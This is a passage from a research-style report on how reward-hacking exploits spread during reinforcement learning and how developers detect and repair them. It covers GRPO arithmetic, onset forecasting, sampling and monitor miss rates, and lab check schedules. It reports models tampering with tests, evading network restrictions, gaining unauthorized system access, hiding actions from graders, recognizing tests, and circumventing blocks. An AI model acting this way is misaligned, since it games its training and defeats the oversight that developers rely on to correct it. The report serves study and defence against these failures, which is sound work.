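In the paper's video site example, the total value is the sum of the scores for advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and well-being, and the squared scores can't add up to more than 100. Sensitivity is then highest for the attribute with the lowest score. Suppose the scores start at 1, 2, 5 and 8.4, for a total of about 16.4, and the proxy can include two attributes. The person should choose the two lowest, revenue and quality. At first, moving resources to them from well-being adds more value than it removes. But if no score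 can fall below zero and the optimizer runs to the end, revenue and quality each reach about 7.1, diversity and well-being fall to zero, and the total drops to about 14.1. The best possible total is 20, with every score at 5.

In the proof, the gain from trading less sensitive attributes for more sensitive ones is proportional to the distance from the starting point for small moves, while the error from treating the sensitivities as constant is proportional to the square of that distance. The gain is therefore larger than the error close enough to the start. If this safe region has radius R, the optimizer moves at speed v, and the person intervenes every T units of time, improvement is certain as long as vT is less than R.

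Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume an instant swap, but their speed limit can be roughly adjusted for correction lag. If the new proxy takes effect L units of time after the person observes the world, the optimizer can move a distance v(T + L) from the observed state before the next replacement, so the speed limit becomes about R/(T + L). Even constant checking can't raise it above R/L. A longer lag requires a slower optimizer, but there is no maximum lag as there is with the broomstick, because a bounded speed makes the distance grow in proportion to the lag instead of exponentially.

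The theorem also requires a cooperative setting. The person must see the true state of the world, know which attributes matter most in that state, and still be able to change the proxy or switch the optimizer off. The optimizer must be efficient, sacrificing an omitted attribute only as far as the gain in the proxy requires. An inefficient optimizer could destroy a huge amount of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, so the best guaranteed result would come from switching it off immediately. Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem guarantees some improvement but not how much, and the guarantee ends when the included attributes and the best omitted one are equally sensitive.

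A different guarantee comes from the theory of online learning, in which a program makes a series of choices and learns from their results. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, studied what happens when those results arrive late, as when a website has to choose advertisements for new visitors before it has recorded whether earlier visitors clicked. They measured performance by regret, the difference between the total reward of the best fixed choice in hindsight and the reward the program earned.

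If the results of each choice follow fixed probabilities, delay only adds to the regret. The extra cost is at most

Σ Δᵢ Gᵢ,

where Δᵢ is the average loss from making choice i instead of the best one, and Gᵢ is the expected value of the largest number of results for that choice that are outstanding at once. Suppose that one advertisement attracts clicks from 5% of visitors and another from 3%, and that no more than 100 results are ever outstanding. The delay then costs at most 0.02 × 100 = 2 clicks on average, whether the site has a thousand visitors or a million. The program may keep showing the worse advertisement while it waits, but once the results arrive they are as informative as if they had come at once.

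If the results can change in any way, even in response to the program's past choices, delay multiplies the regret. Joulani and colleagues prove their bound by running several copies of an ordinary learning program. Each copy makes a choice and waits for the result before choosing again, and a new copy starts whenever all the others are waiting. With a constant delay of 99 rounds, 100 copies take turns, and each learns from a hundredth of the results. For a typical program, whose regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, this makes the bound ten times larger. The average regret per round still shrinks towards zero.

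Low regret means doing nearly as well as the best fixed choice, which is a weaker guarantee for proxies than it sounds. Every fixed proxy may be incomplete, so a developer could match the best one available and still have a bad system. The bounds also assume that the delay of a result doesn't depend on what happened, but developers usually take longer to notice a subtle exploit than an obvious one.

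### Bounded loss and a reliable signal

The broomstick equation and the online-learning bounds both assume an accurate signal that arrives late, but they lead to opposite conclusions about long delays because only online learning bounds the loss per step. The broomstick's error can grow without limit while the controller waits, whereas a wrong choice of advertisement loses no more on the hundredth visitor than on the first. The same distinction appears in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. When a single step can cause any amount of loss, immediate shutdown is the best guarantee, but efficiency together with limited speed makes correction safe again. Limiting speed is thus one way to bound the loss, though online learning bounds it without such a limit, since results may change completely from one round to the next.

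In ordinary training, the loss per step is usually bounded because a batch contains a fixed number of attempts, and a bad attempt wastes a little compute and slightly strengthens a bad habit. A deployed agent that can cause irreversible damage has no such bound. Where the bound does hold, success depends mainly on whether the human signal stays reliable. Late feedback adds at most the length of the lag times the largest loss per step, but if the people checking for an exploit are misled by it, the loss continues for as long as the system runs. The online-learning bounds for random delays also require the average delay to be finite, and a failure that nobody ever notices has an infinite delay.

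The spread rate determines how much of the possible loss occurs. In the invented run with a lag of 100 steps, doubling the spread rate would increase the number of exploited attempts from about 2,750 to more than 31,000.

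## Measuring how fast an exploit spreads during training

In a real training run, nobody knows the spread rate in advance, so developers have to estimate it from how often an exploit appears in successive batches of attempts. An estimate that is good at step 50 may no longer hold at step 100 because of how the training algorithm turns rewards into changes in the model.

### How group-based training treats a rare success

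Many current runs use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, often 8 or 16. The algorithm calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

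Suppose a share p of the attempts earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The average is then p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). As Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows, each success gets an advantage of

(1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p)/p),

and each failure gets −√(p/(1 − p)). In an evenly split group these are 1 and −1. If only one attempt in 16 succeeds, its advantage is √15, or about 3.9, while each of the 15 failures gets about −0.26. So if a model can't yet solve a problem, and one attempt happens to pass by tampering with the tests, training reinforces that attempt almost four times as strongly as a success in an evenly split group.

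Honest successes reduce this effect. If the exploit and eight honest solutions all pass, each of the nine gets an advantage of about 0.88, so training reinforces the exploit no more than it reinforces each honest solution.

The large advantage also comes into play only when the exploit turns up. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate how much a whole group changes the model. If k of G attempts succeed, the size of the update is proportional to

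√(k(G − k))/G,

which is 0.24 for one success in 16 and 0.5 for an even split. It is zero if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, because there is nothing to compare. When one attempt in 1,000 uses an exploit and nothing else succeeds, about 98% of groups of 16 contain no success at all. In Bay and Yearick's simplest model, where a single parameter sets the log odds of success, the average update is then about 125 times smaller than when half of the attempts succeed. The exploit starts slowly, but every reinforcement makes it turn up more often, so its growth accelerates.

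### Reading the spread rate off a plot

The logistic curve from the previous section ignores this acceleration and treats ρ as constant. Its advantage is that it makes ρ easy to measure. If p₀ is the share at the start and t is the number of steps since then,

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) + ρt.

The left side is the log odds of the exploit, which form a straight line with slope ρ when plotted against the training step. In the invented run, the exploit's share is about 2.0% at step 60 and 12.9% at step 100. The log odds rise from −3.91 to −1.91 over those 40 steps, so ρ is 2/40, or 0.05.

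At that rate, the share of attempts that use the exploit takes about 46 steps to grow from 0.1% to 1%, another 48 to reach 10%, and 44 more to reach 50%, at about step 138. The share is therefore below 10% for about the first two-thirds of that time.

Real curves are less regular. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) derives exponential growth in the ratio between two behaviours from an idealized update rule, but warns that ordinary gradient updates do not follow the rule exactly. Experiments with very small models show this difference. For *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), researchers at the AI company Prime Intellect trained a 1-billion-parameter model to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. They ran the experiment separately for several words. The last column of the table gives the average ρ implied by the logistic formula.

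| Rewarded word | Share of stories at the start | Steps to reach half | Average ρ per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 0.06 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 0.13 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 0.12 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 0.23 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 0.22 |

The rarest word spread at about a quarter of the rate of the two most common ones. This comparison is rough, because the words also differ in how well they suit a forest story, and 0.16% is only one story in 640, but the pattern matches the GRPO calculation. In another experiment, which rewarded the word "silver", the share of responses containing it stayed near zero for a while and then rose to about half in roughly 20 steps. The hidden reward varied most within groups when between 34% and 58% of responses contained the word, close to the even split at which an update is largest.

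A spread rate measured while an exploit is rare is therefore likely to be too low. If the slope is 0.05 when the share reaches 1%, a developer would expect the exploit to reach half of all attempts in 92 steps. If the slope then rises to 0.2, it takes 23 steps. It is safer to re-estimate ρ at every check and to plan for a steeper slope than the latest one, especially since the earliest points on the plot are based on only a few exploited attempts.

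### Whether a rare exploit takes off

Some exploits never reach the steep part of the curve. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) studied this with small models that play text puzzles. A key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. The researchers controlled how often the model's earlier training data showed a player switching to the hammer at the right time. Switching is a legitimate move, but the algorithm reinforces it in the same way as an exploit.

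Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch tools for none of the nine obstacles tested, 53 learned it for all nine, and only 19 learned it for some. In one run, the model's probability of switching at one obstacle rose by 93 percentage points, even though it never tried switching there during training. An exploit that works on a few problems could presumably spread to others in the same way.

The expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win, calculated from the model before training, predicted whether the behaviour would spread. About 35 such groups gave a 50% chance that it would, 10 gave about 10%, and 80 gave about 90%. The threshold varied with the learning rate, the algorithm and model size.

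In the invented run, 1,000 attempts per step make about 62 groups of 16. An exploit that starts at one attempt in 1,000 appears in about one group per step, so if the same threshold held, it would have even odds of taking off in a run of 35 steps. An exploit that starts at one attempt in 100,000 would need 3,500 steps for the same odds. Rarer exploits are therefore more likely to take off in longer runs. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues multiplied the training budget by four or eight, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that none had learned before.

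A rare exploit can die out during training if honest attempts usually succeed. The switch declined this way in the puzzles where it was very rare and the key usually worked. Training kept reinforcing the key and cut the switch's already tiny probability by a quarter to a half. Prime Intellect therefore goes a little too far in concluding that no starting frequency is low enough to be safe and that rare exploits are merely slow to spread.

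### Predicting the onset

Because chance plays such a large part, a forecast has to give a range of dates. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to produce such forecasts before a run begins. They first collected records of 325 training runs under 33 recipes. A recipe consists of the initial model, the problems, their order and the training settings. The runs contained over 19.3 million attempts at programming problems by two models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. In most runs, the model could pass by writing its own test function, which the checker would then run. In the others, it could pass by memorizing the example tests in the prompt.

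Deng and colleagues defined onset as the first step at which at least 50% of attempts were hacks. Studies use different thresholds, which affects comparisons between them. In the invented run, the exploit passes the 25% threshold that Beigi and colleagues used at about step 116, about 22 steps before it reaches 50%.

The initial hacking rate was a poor guide to the onset. One model hacked more often than another before training yet took much longer to reach the threshold. The same initial model also reached it at very different times when the researchers changed the learning rate, the order of the problems or the number of attempts at each one, and even repeated runs of a single recipe varied. The onset depends on how the exploit competes once training starts. Among attempts that passed only the example tests, ordinary faulty code was fairly common and blatant hard-coding was much rarer,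 but hard-coding eventually took over.

For each problem, their simulator, SimHack, stores only the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack and anything else, not the model's billions of parameters. At each simulated step it draws attempts from these probabilities, scores them much as GRPO would, and adjusts the probabilities for every problem, including those not in the current batch. The researchers estimated the size of these adjustments from ten real runs of the smaller model, all with the same recipe. They then simulated eight recipes for the larger model, 100 times each, and compared the results with ten real runs per recipe.

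The simulator's predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average. When the researchers used five real runs of a recipe to predict the median of the other five, the average error was 23.5%. The simulator also ranked the recipes better, with a correlation of 0.85 against 0.67. One recipe with a low learning rate slightly lowers both average errors, because both methods had an error of exactly zero on it. That would happen if its runs never reached the threshold, since such runs count as having their onset at the last step. Over the other seven recipes, the average error was 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the real runs.

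A developer worried about correction lag cares more about an unusually early onset than about the median one. The simulator was only slightly better than the five real runs at predicting the earliest fifth of onsets, with an average loss of 7.9% against 8.3%, and it did much worse than the real runs for a recipe with 32 attempts per problem. However, it needs little compute. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, less than three runs of the larger model, and the simulations themselves took almost none.

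More attempts per problem tended to bring the onset forward when the number of problems per step was fixed. Deng and colleagues kept 16 problems in each step and raised the attempts per problem from 16 to as many as 64, so the model made up to four times as many attempts and each group was more likely to contain a hack. In the puzzle experiments, which fixed the total at about 102,400 attempts, larger groups made takeoff less likely. Nine of ten runs took off with groups of 4 or 16, but only one of ten with groups of 256. With a fixed total, larger groups mean fewer groups, and a second success in the same group adds little.

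The order of the problems also had a large effect. The common practice of starting with the easy ones led to an earlier onset than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this leaves the hard problems for late in training, when there are few correct solutions to compete with the hacks. They also designed new orders by hand and tested four with late predicted onsets in real runs. On average, hacking reached the threshold 96.6% later under these orders than under four standard ones, and accuracy before that point was 4.7% higher in relative terms.

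Nearly doubling the time to onset could help a repair loop a great deal or hardly at all. If the new order slows the exploit's growth throughout, ρ in the invented run would fall from 0.05 to about 0.025, and a repair with a lag of 100 steps would arrive when 1.3% of attempts used the exploit instead of 13%. But if the new order only prolongs the quiet period and the steep rise is as fast as before, a team that first notices the exploit during the rise gains no time. These cases can't be told apart from the time of onset alone, so developers who compare problem orders should also compare the slopes of the log odds.

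### Competition from honest solutions

Prime Intellect calls reward hacking a problem of dynamics, because the same loophole can spread quickly or slowly depending on what else the model can learn from. In the experiments with "silver", the model earned reward for using that hidden word and for following visible instructions, such as writing exactly five sentences without commas. When the model had to satisfy every instruction to earn any visible reward, it almost never did, and the hidden word reached half of the responses in 38 steps. When only the easiest instruction counted, the model satisfied it from the start, and the word took 47 steps to reach half. When the visible reward was the average over seven instructions, which the model could improve gradually, the word took 77 steps.

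GRPO's arithmetic may explain why. If every attempt in a group gets the same visible reward, whether high or low, only the hidden reward distinguishes them. For the same reason, a badly chosen extra rule can backfire. Banning the letter "v" rules out "silver", but it increased hacking, apparently because it made the visible task much harder. When the model was told not to write about metals, hacking took off at step 41 instead of step 64. However, Prime Intellect gives only one figure for each condition, and Deng and colleagues' results varied between repeated runs, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

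Other studies fit this explanation. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, got more consistent hacking after they switched to programming problems so hard that a strong commercial model solved only about 5% of them. In Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic game, some models began hacking when the true reward stopped improving. In other models, the true reward fell as hacking rose, which means these models gave up a skill they already had.

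### Models that learn an exploit and models that don't

In the arithmetic game, models differed widely even with the same loophole and the same training. Hacking rates started near zero, even after fine-tuning on the sample solutions that included a few exploits. Most of the models then learned to exploit the check within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and two, with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters, reached peak hacking rates of 80–90%. Two smaller models stayed below 20%, and Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero.

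Some of this resistance depended on the starting point. In a second experiment, Khalifa and colleagues fixed the number of sample solutions at 2,000 and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them exploits. Hacking began earlier when the samples contained more exploits. Llama 3.2 3B, one of the two models that had stayed below 20%, now reached about 80% with all three shares, and only the speed differed. Qwen2.5 3B levelled off at about 19% with the lowest share and at 45–52% with the higher ones. A logistic curve that always rises to 100% would not fit such a model. When the researchers removed every exploit from the samples for their most susceptible model, hacking stayed near zero for the whole run.

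*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, showed that a model which learned to hack its programming tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated ways. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with three exploits and four open models of 7 billion to 120 billion parameters. When the prompt described the exploits but told the models not to use them, all four learned to use them under most settings. When the models knew of the exploits only from earlier training on invented articles about them, both Olmo models learned to hack but neither GPT-OSS model did.

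Even for the successful runs with models trained on articles, the researchers had to enlarge the groups and relax the limit on how much one update can raise the probability of an attempt. A weaker penalty for moving away from the original model also made hacking start sooner. One Olmo run learned to hack, collapsed to almost no reward, and later learned to hack again more robustly, for reasons the researchers could not explain.

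*Investigating reward hacking*, from the research group EleutherAI, describes a collection of about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Qwen 3 models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly or not at all, unless the researchers asked them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the rewards from a flawed checker and a secure one grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself, and part of that gap came from faulty code that wasn't an attempt to hack. After fine-tuning on 13 kinds of exploit, GPT-OSS 20B used other kinds without being asked in about 25% of cases, and Qwen 3 32B did so in under 5%.

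A model's record in one environment is weak evidence of how fast an exploit will spread in another. EleutherAI suspected that Qwen 3 models are slow to carry hacking over from one problem to another, but that can't be true in every setting. Deng and colleagues' runs all used Qwen 3 models, and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 was one of the two that peaked at 80–90% in the arithmetic game. GPT-OSS generalized readily for EleutherAI but was the family that failed to learn from articles in the British replication.

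### From steps to hours, and from small models to large ones

People measure detection and repair times in hours, so they need to know how long a training step takes. The figures below are calculated from the running times and step counts in three of the studies.

| Study | Model size (parameters) | Time per step | Time for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect | 1 billion | 18 seconds | 30 minutes |
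| Deng and colleagues | 0.6 billion | 50 seconds | 1.4 hours |
| Deng and colleagues | 4 billion | 3.8 minutes | 6.4 hours |
| Khalifa and colleagues | 3–8 billion | at most 5.8 minutes | at most 9.6 hours |

At Prime Intellect's speed, "silver" rose from near zero to half of all responses in about six minutes. At the speed of the 4-billion-parameter model, an exploit with the invented run's ρ of 0.05 would go from one attempt in 1,000 to half of all attempts in under nine hours. A team that stopped checking in the evening could find the exploit in half of all attempts by morning. If detection took 72 hours, training at that speed would run for more than 1,100 steps in the meantime.

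These times do not carry over to frontier runs, which train the largest and most capable models. Larger models and longer tasks usually make each step slower, as the two models in Deng and colleagues' runs illustrate, which gives people more time to react. But a larger batch contains more attempts, so a rare exploit is more likely to appear in each step.

The small experiments are better evidence for the mechanism than for its speed. Exploits spread slowly at first and then steeply because of the way GRPO compares attempts, which does not depend on model size. The ranking of recipes by risk may also carry over to larger models, since the simulator's estimates from a 0.6-billion-parameter model worked for one nearly seven times larger, although both models came from the same family and were tested on the same problems. The effect of model size is unclear. Larger models were often more susceptible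 in the arithmetic game, whereas Prime Intellect found that a 3-billion-parameter model took slightly longer to hack than one with 1 billion.

The experimenters also knew about the loophole from the start and deliberately left it open. The developers of *MiMo-V2.6*, a large model, removed later versions of the code from each task, cut off network access to published fixes, and audited the training as it ran. The exploits that remain after such screening are probably rarer at the start than a planted one, but the developers don't know what to look for and can't plot the spread of these exploits until they have found them. Deng and colleagues cite an August 2026 account from Anthropic as evidence that new exploits and loopholes had begun to appear faster than developers could filter and fix them.

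## Choosing how often to check, and how many samples

Developers usually discover an exploit by reading a sample of the model's attempts. If a share p of all attempts uses the exploit and a checker reads n of them at random, the chance that none of the n uses it is (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one use is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

A sample of 200 attempts has about an 87% chance of catching an exploit that appears in 1% of attempts, but only an 18% chance if it appears in 0.1%. For a 95% chance, the checker has to read about 3/p attempts, where p is the fraction of attempts that use the exploit. That is 300 attempts when p is 1% and 3,000 when p is 0.1%.

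Large developers need large samples to catch rare exploits. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's tests and risks, describes an automated review of several hundred thousand attempts from across the model's training. In about 0.05% of attempts, the model tried to get around network restrictions to download data that would let it skip the assigned work. It succeeded in about 0.01% of all attempts. A sample of 200 attempts would have had only about a 10% chance of containing even one such try.

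### The interval between checks

In the invented training run, the exploit reaches half of all attempts at about step 138. Suppose a checker reads 200 attempts at a time, and confirmation, repair and rollout take another 28 steps, as in the earlier timeline. The table gives the median outcome.

| Steps between checks | Step of detection | Steps left before the exploit reaches half | Share when the repair takes effect | Exploited attempts by then |
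|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 118 | 1.1% | 200 |
| 50 | 50 | 88 | 4.7% | 950 |
| 100 | 100 | 38 | 38% | 9,400 |

All three schedules leave time for a repair before the exploit reaches half, but the slowest leaves only 10 steps to spare. Checks every 10 steps find the exploit by step 40 in 96% of cases, while checks every 50 steps miss it at step 50 about 9% of the time and then find it at step 100. The table assumes that the exploit appears just after a check. If a check on the 100-step schedule fell 40 steps after the exploit's first use, it would miss the exploit 23% of the time, and the exploit would then pass half before the next check.

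A developer can choose an interval by working backwards from the largest acceptable share. If that share is 10%, which the exploit reaches at about step 94, a 28-step repair has to begin by step 66. Checks every 10 steps almost always meet that deadline, checks every 50 steps meet it 91% of the time, and checks every 100 steps miss it.

A larger sample can't make up for a long interval between checks. Reading 2,000 attempts every 100 steps takes as much work as reading 200 every 10 steps, but finds nothing before step 100. Spreading the same work over every step, at 20 attempts each, would find the exploit only two or three steps sooner on average than checking every 10 steps. Doubling the total reading brings detection forward by at most 14 steps, the time a rare exploit takes to double its share, or by at most 3.5 steps for an exploit that spreads four times as fast.

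One person needs ten hours to read 200 attempts at three minutes each, and the invented run completes ten steps in that time. Developers therefore leave most of the reading to other models, which miss some exploits.

### Exploits that the checker does not recognize

If the checker recognizes only a fraction r of the uses it reads, the chance of detection falls to

1 − (1 − rp)^n.

If a check recognizes only one in five uses of an exploit, it will miss more. For an exploit used 1% of the time, the chance that a sample of 200 catches it falls from 87% to 33%. In the invented run, the median detection with checks every 10 steps moves from step 20 to step 50. With checks every 50 steps, the check at step 50 succeeds only 38% of the time, so the exploit usually isn't detected until step 100.

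This calculation assumes that each miss is due to chance. If the checker can never recognize one kind of exploit, reading more samples won't help it find that kind. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how many cases of cheating its monitor misses by testing it on examples that people had found by hand, and it treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. The estimate may still be too favourable, because people find the more noticeable examples first.

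Exploits can also be hardest to recognize when they are rare. EleutherAI fine-tuned a model on exploits and searched the reasoning before each exploit it produced for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". At an early checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), 35 of 56 exploits had no such word in their reasoning. Later, when exploits were common, only 32 of 192 lacked one. The early exploits looked accidental, as if ordinary reasoning had happened to produce exploitative code.

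Human reviewers can also lower r. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. One precaution is to track a measure that doesn't depend on recognizing the exploit. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) also counts a run as hacking if its rate of correct answers falls below half the original model's. The rate fell that far only in some set-ups, and the researchers regard this as a way of hacking the monitor.

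The formula also assumes that the checker samples from all the attempts. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January, which was found only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had a model read the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Anthropic found no other case as serious.

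### Reading the highest-scoring attempts

Exploits score well, so they are concentrated among the highest-scoring attempts. If 10% of attempts pass the tests, an exploit used in 0.1% of all attempts makes up 1% of the passing ones. Reading 200 passing attempts then finds it 87% of the time, compared with 18% for 200 drawn at random from all attempts. This advantage shrinks as the model improves, and once half of all attempts pass, the chance of finding the exploit falls to 33%.

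Checkers who read only top scores miss failed exploit attempts, which are an early warning because the model may succeed later. About four in five of Mythos Preview's attempts to get around the network restrictions failed, and most of those probably scored poorly. Such checkers also miss exploits that raise a bad score to a mediocre one, which training can still reinforce. In the coding experiment by Beigi and colleagues, an attempt counted as a hack only if it scored at least 0.8 on the flawed tests and below 0.1 on the complete ones.

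Reading only passing attempts also exaggerates how common an exploit is. Before plotting the exploit's spread, the checker has to multiply its share of passing attempts by the overall pass rate. A sensible compromise is to read some passing attempts and some chosen at random. With 100 of each, the chance of catching the exploit that appears in 0.1% of attempts is still 67%.

### Signs that come before the exploit

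A model may learn how to exploit a proxy before it does so often. Beigi and colleagues call this ability PRIME, short for Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation, and measured it while training a 14-billion-parameter coding model. At each checkpoint, they showed the model the same programs, which all passed the flawed tests but failed the complete ones, and asked whether each program solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and what trick it used. Two other models graded each answer from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of programs for which all three answers earned at least 4.

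The score passed 0.35 at about step 124, roughly 40 steps before hacking reached the researchers' onset threshold of 25%. Among checkpoints with less than 5% hacking, those with a low score averaged 5% hacking 20 steps later, while those with a high score averaged 37%. A rise from under 5% to 37% in 20 steps implies a spread rate of at least 0.12 per step, so a team that checked every 50 steps could miss the whole rise.

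The 40-step lead overstates the score's value, because 25% is a late point of comparison. A random sample of 200 has a 98% chance of catching an exploit that occurs 2% of the time, if the checker recognizes it. The score is more useful for judging which low rates are about to climb. The researchers built their test programs from three loopholes they already knew, and the score gives no direct warning of an unknown one. When they blocked two of the three loopholes late in training, the model switched to the third, and a version of the measure specific to that loophole gave only 12 to 17 steps' warning. A high score can also be a false alarm. After the researchers switched to the complete tests, hacking fell to 3% but the score stayed at about 0.73.

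EleutherAI used importance sampling to try to estimate the probability of exploits too rare to appear in an ordinary sample. This method makes a rare event more common, then corrects for the increase. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of their model to produce exploits, took the opening words of the copy's reasoning, and had the original model continue from them. They weighted each resulting exploit by P/Q, where P is the probability that the original model would write that opening and Q is the probability that the copy would. If P is one in a million and Q is one in a hundred, each exploit counts as one ten-thousandth of an exploit.

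The first estimates were far too low. At the first checkpoint, about 0.03% of the model's attempts used an exploit, but the estimate was 100,000 times smaller. The copy's openings were about exploiting the task, while most early exploits followed reasoning that wasn't about exploiting it, so the method sampled the wrong kind of reasoning. At a later checkpoint, the true rate was 35%, but the estimate was 140%, which is impossible.

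The trend in the estimates was more informative. Its slope over the first three checkpoints perfectly separated the 6 cases in which a kind of exploit later appeared in more than 10% of attempts from the 10 in which it did not. But the task was easy, as EleutherAI acknowledges, because 8 of those 10 cases came from models that had no training on exploits. The experiment also used fine-tuning on examples instead of reinforcement learning, so it is weak evidence of how well the method would forecast a real run.

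### How laboratories schedule their checks

A check shortens the correction lag only if somebody can act on the result. The table lists several checks that Anthropic used or described in 2026.

| Check | Timing | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Automated review of training environments | Before and during training runs | The use of a flawed environment |
| Classifier for sandbox escapes during tests | Before an action takes effect | The action and the rest of the task |
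| Alignment tests before internal use | During a 24-hour window | The model's use as an agent inside the company |
| Tests before release | Mostly on the final version | The release |
| Risk report | Every three to six months | Nothing directly, but it informs later decisions |

Checks during training can lead developers to change the run. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and went back to a checkpoint from three days earlier. Tests before release come too late for such a change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that developers save versions throughout training, but that the reported tests use the final version unless otherwise stated. The three-month interval for risk reports, taken from SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment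 concerns* (2026), would be about 2,200 steps in the invented run.

Anthropic introduced the 24-hour window for Mythos Preview. A team ran about a dozen kinds of test, including a replay of a week of real coding requests from its staff, and research leaders reviewed the findings before allowing wider use. The tests missed the most concerning behaviours, which appeared only during monitored internal use. Anthropic says this was because its automated auditor imitated very long tasks poorly, the short window drew attention to blatant failures, and many of the worst behaviours were rare. To have a 95% chance of detecting a behaviour that occurs in 0.01% of transcripts, a team must check about 30,000 transcripts.

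Until the summer of 2026, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, and only after the tests had finished. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out in a letter to the company that one incident in April went undetected for about three months. Anthropic found it in a review that began two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests did not reveal misalignment this severe, and it has since added a deliberately misconfigured test with no permitted solution.

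OpenAI also combines several kinds of check, including fixed tests, monitoring during training and internal use, simulated deployment and adversarial audits (*How we measure alignment*, 2026). For internal use, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a sequence of first probing the model's internal activity, then using a reviewing model and investigating agents, and finally involving people who can intervene before an incident escalates. Outside evaluators may also check during development. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI studying training, tests and internal use.

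Models increasingly recognize tests, which makes a clean result harder to interpret. In about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues anticipated in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026). If a model uses an exploit less often when it recognizes a test, detection takes longer, but nobody knows how much longer.

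Models can also do worse in safety tests than in similar real work, as all six models did in Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026). Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but its success rate rose substantially when it was told the test's correct purpose and fell substantially when it was told a wrong one.

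Reading attempts from the training run itself avoids part of this problem, because the model has no separate test to recognize. But in one training attempt, Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview was working out how to hide certain actions from the grader, and its written reasoning didn't mention this.

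## Repairing a reward in the middle of training

Once developers have confirmed an exploit, they can fix or remove the training environment, penalize the behaviour, return to an earlier checkpoint or stop the run. These options have different drawbacks and different lasting effects on the model.

| Choice | Main cost | What the model keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the environment | Engineering time, usually while training continues | Knowledge of the exploit, and the habit until it fades |
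| Remove the environment | Lost practice on its tasks | The habit, which no longer pays there but meets no correction either |
| Penalize the behaviour | A detector and its mistakes | Any version of the exploit that the detector misses |
| Return to a checkpoint | All the training since then | Whatever the model had already learned by that point |
| Stop the run | Idle computers and a later release | Everything, unless developers also do one of the above |

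### Fixing or removing the environment

A fix works through the same comparison of attempts within a group that spread the exploit. After the fix, an attempt that uses the exploit counts as a failure. GRPO discourages failures strongly when half of the group succeeds, weakly when successes are rare, and not at all when no attempt succeeds.

After a reward is repaired, the model abandons the exploit quickly only if it can sometimes do the task without cheating. If the task is too hard, the model may keep trying the exploit because nothing else earns more reward. Anthropic treats environments that are impossible to solve without cheating as defects, and found that both these and environments vulnerable to cheating contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour.

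A long run can need hundreds of fixes. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of AI agents across 147 environments and made 305 fixes in 114 repositories. The faults included leaked reference answers, solutions that agents could recover from the environment, and broken tasks.

A fix can also be narrower than the exploit. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, and that agents then tried to get around the block with other commands. To stop agents from copying a published answer, removing their access to it is safer than blocking one way of fetching it.

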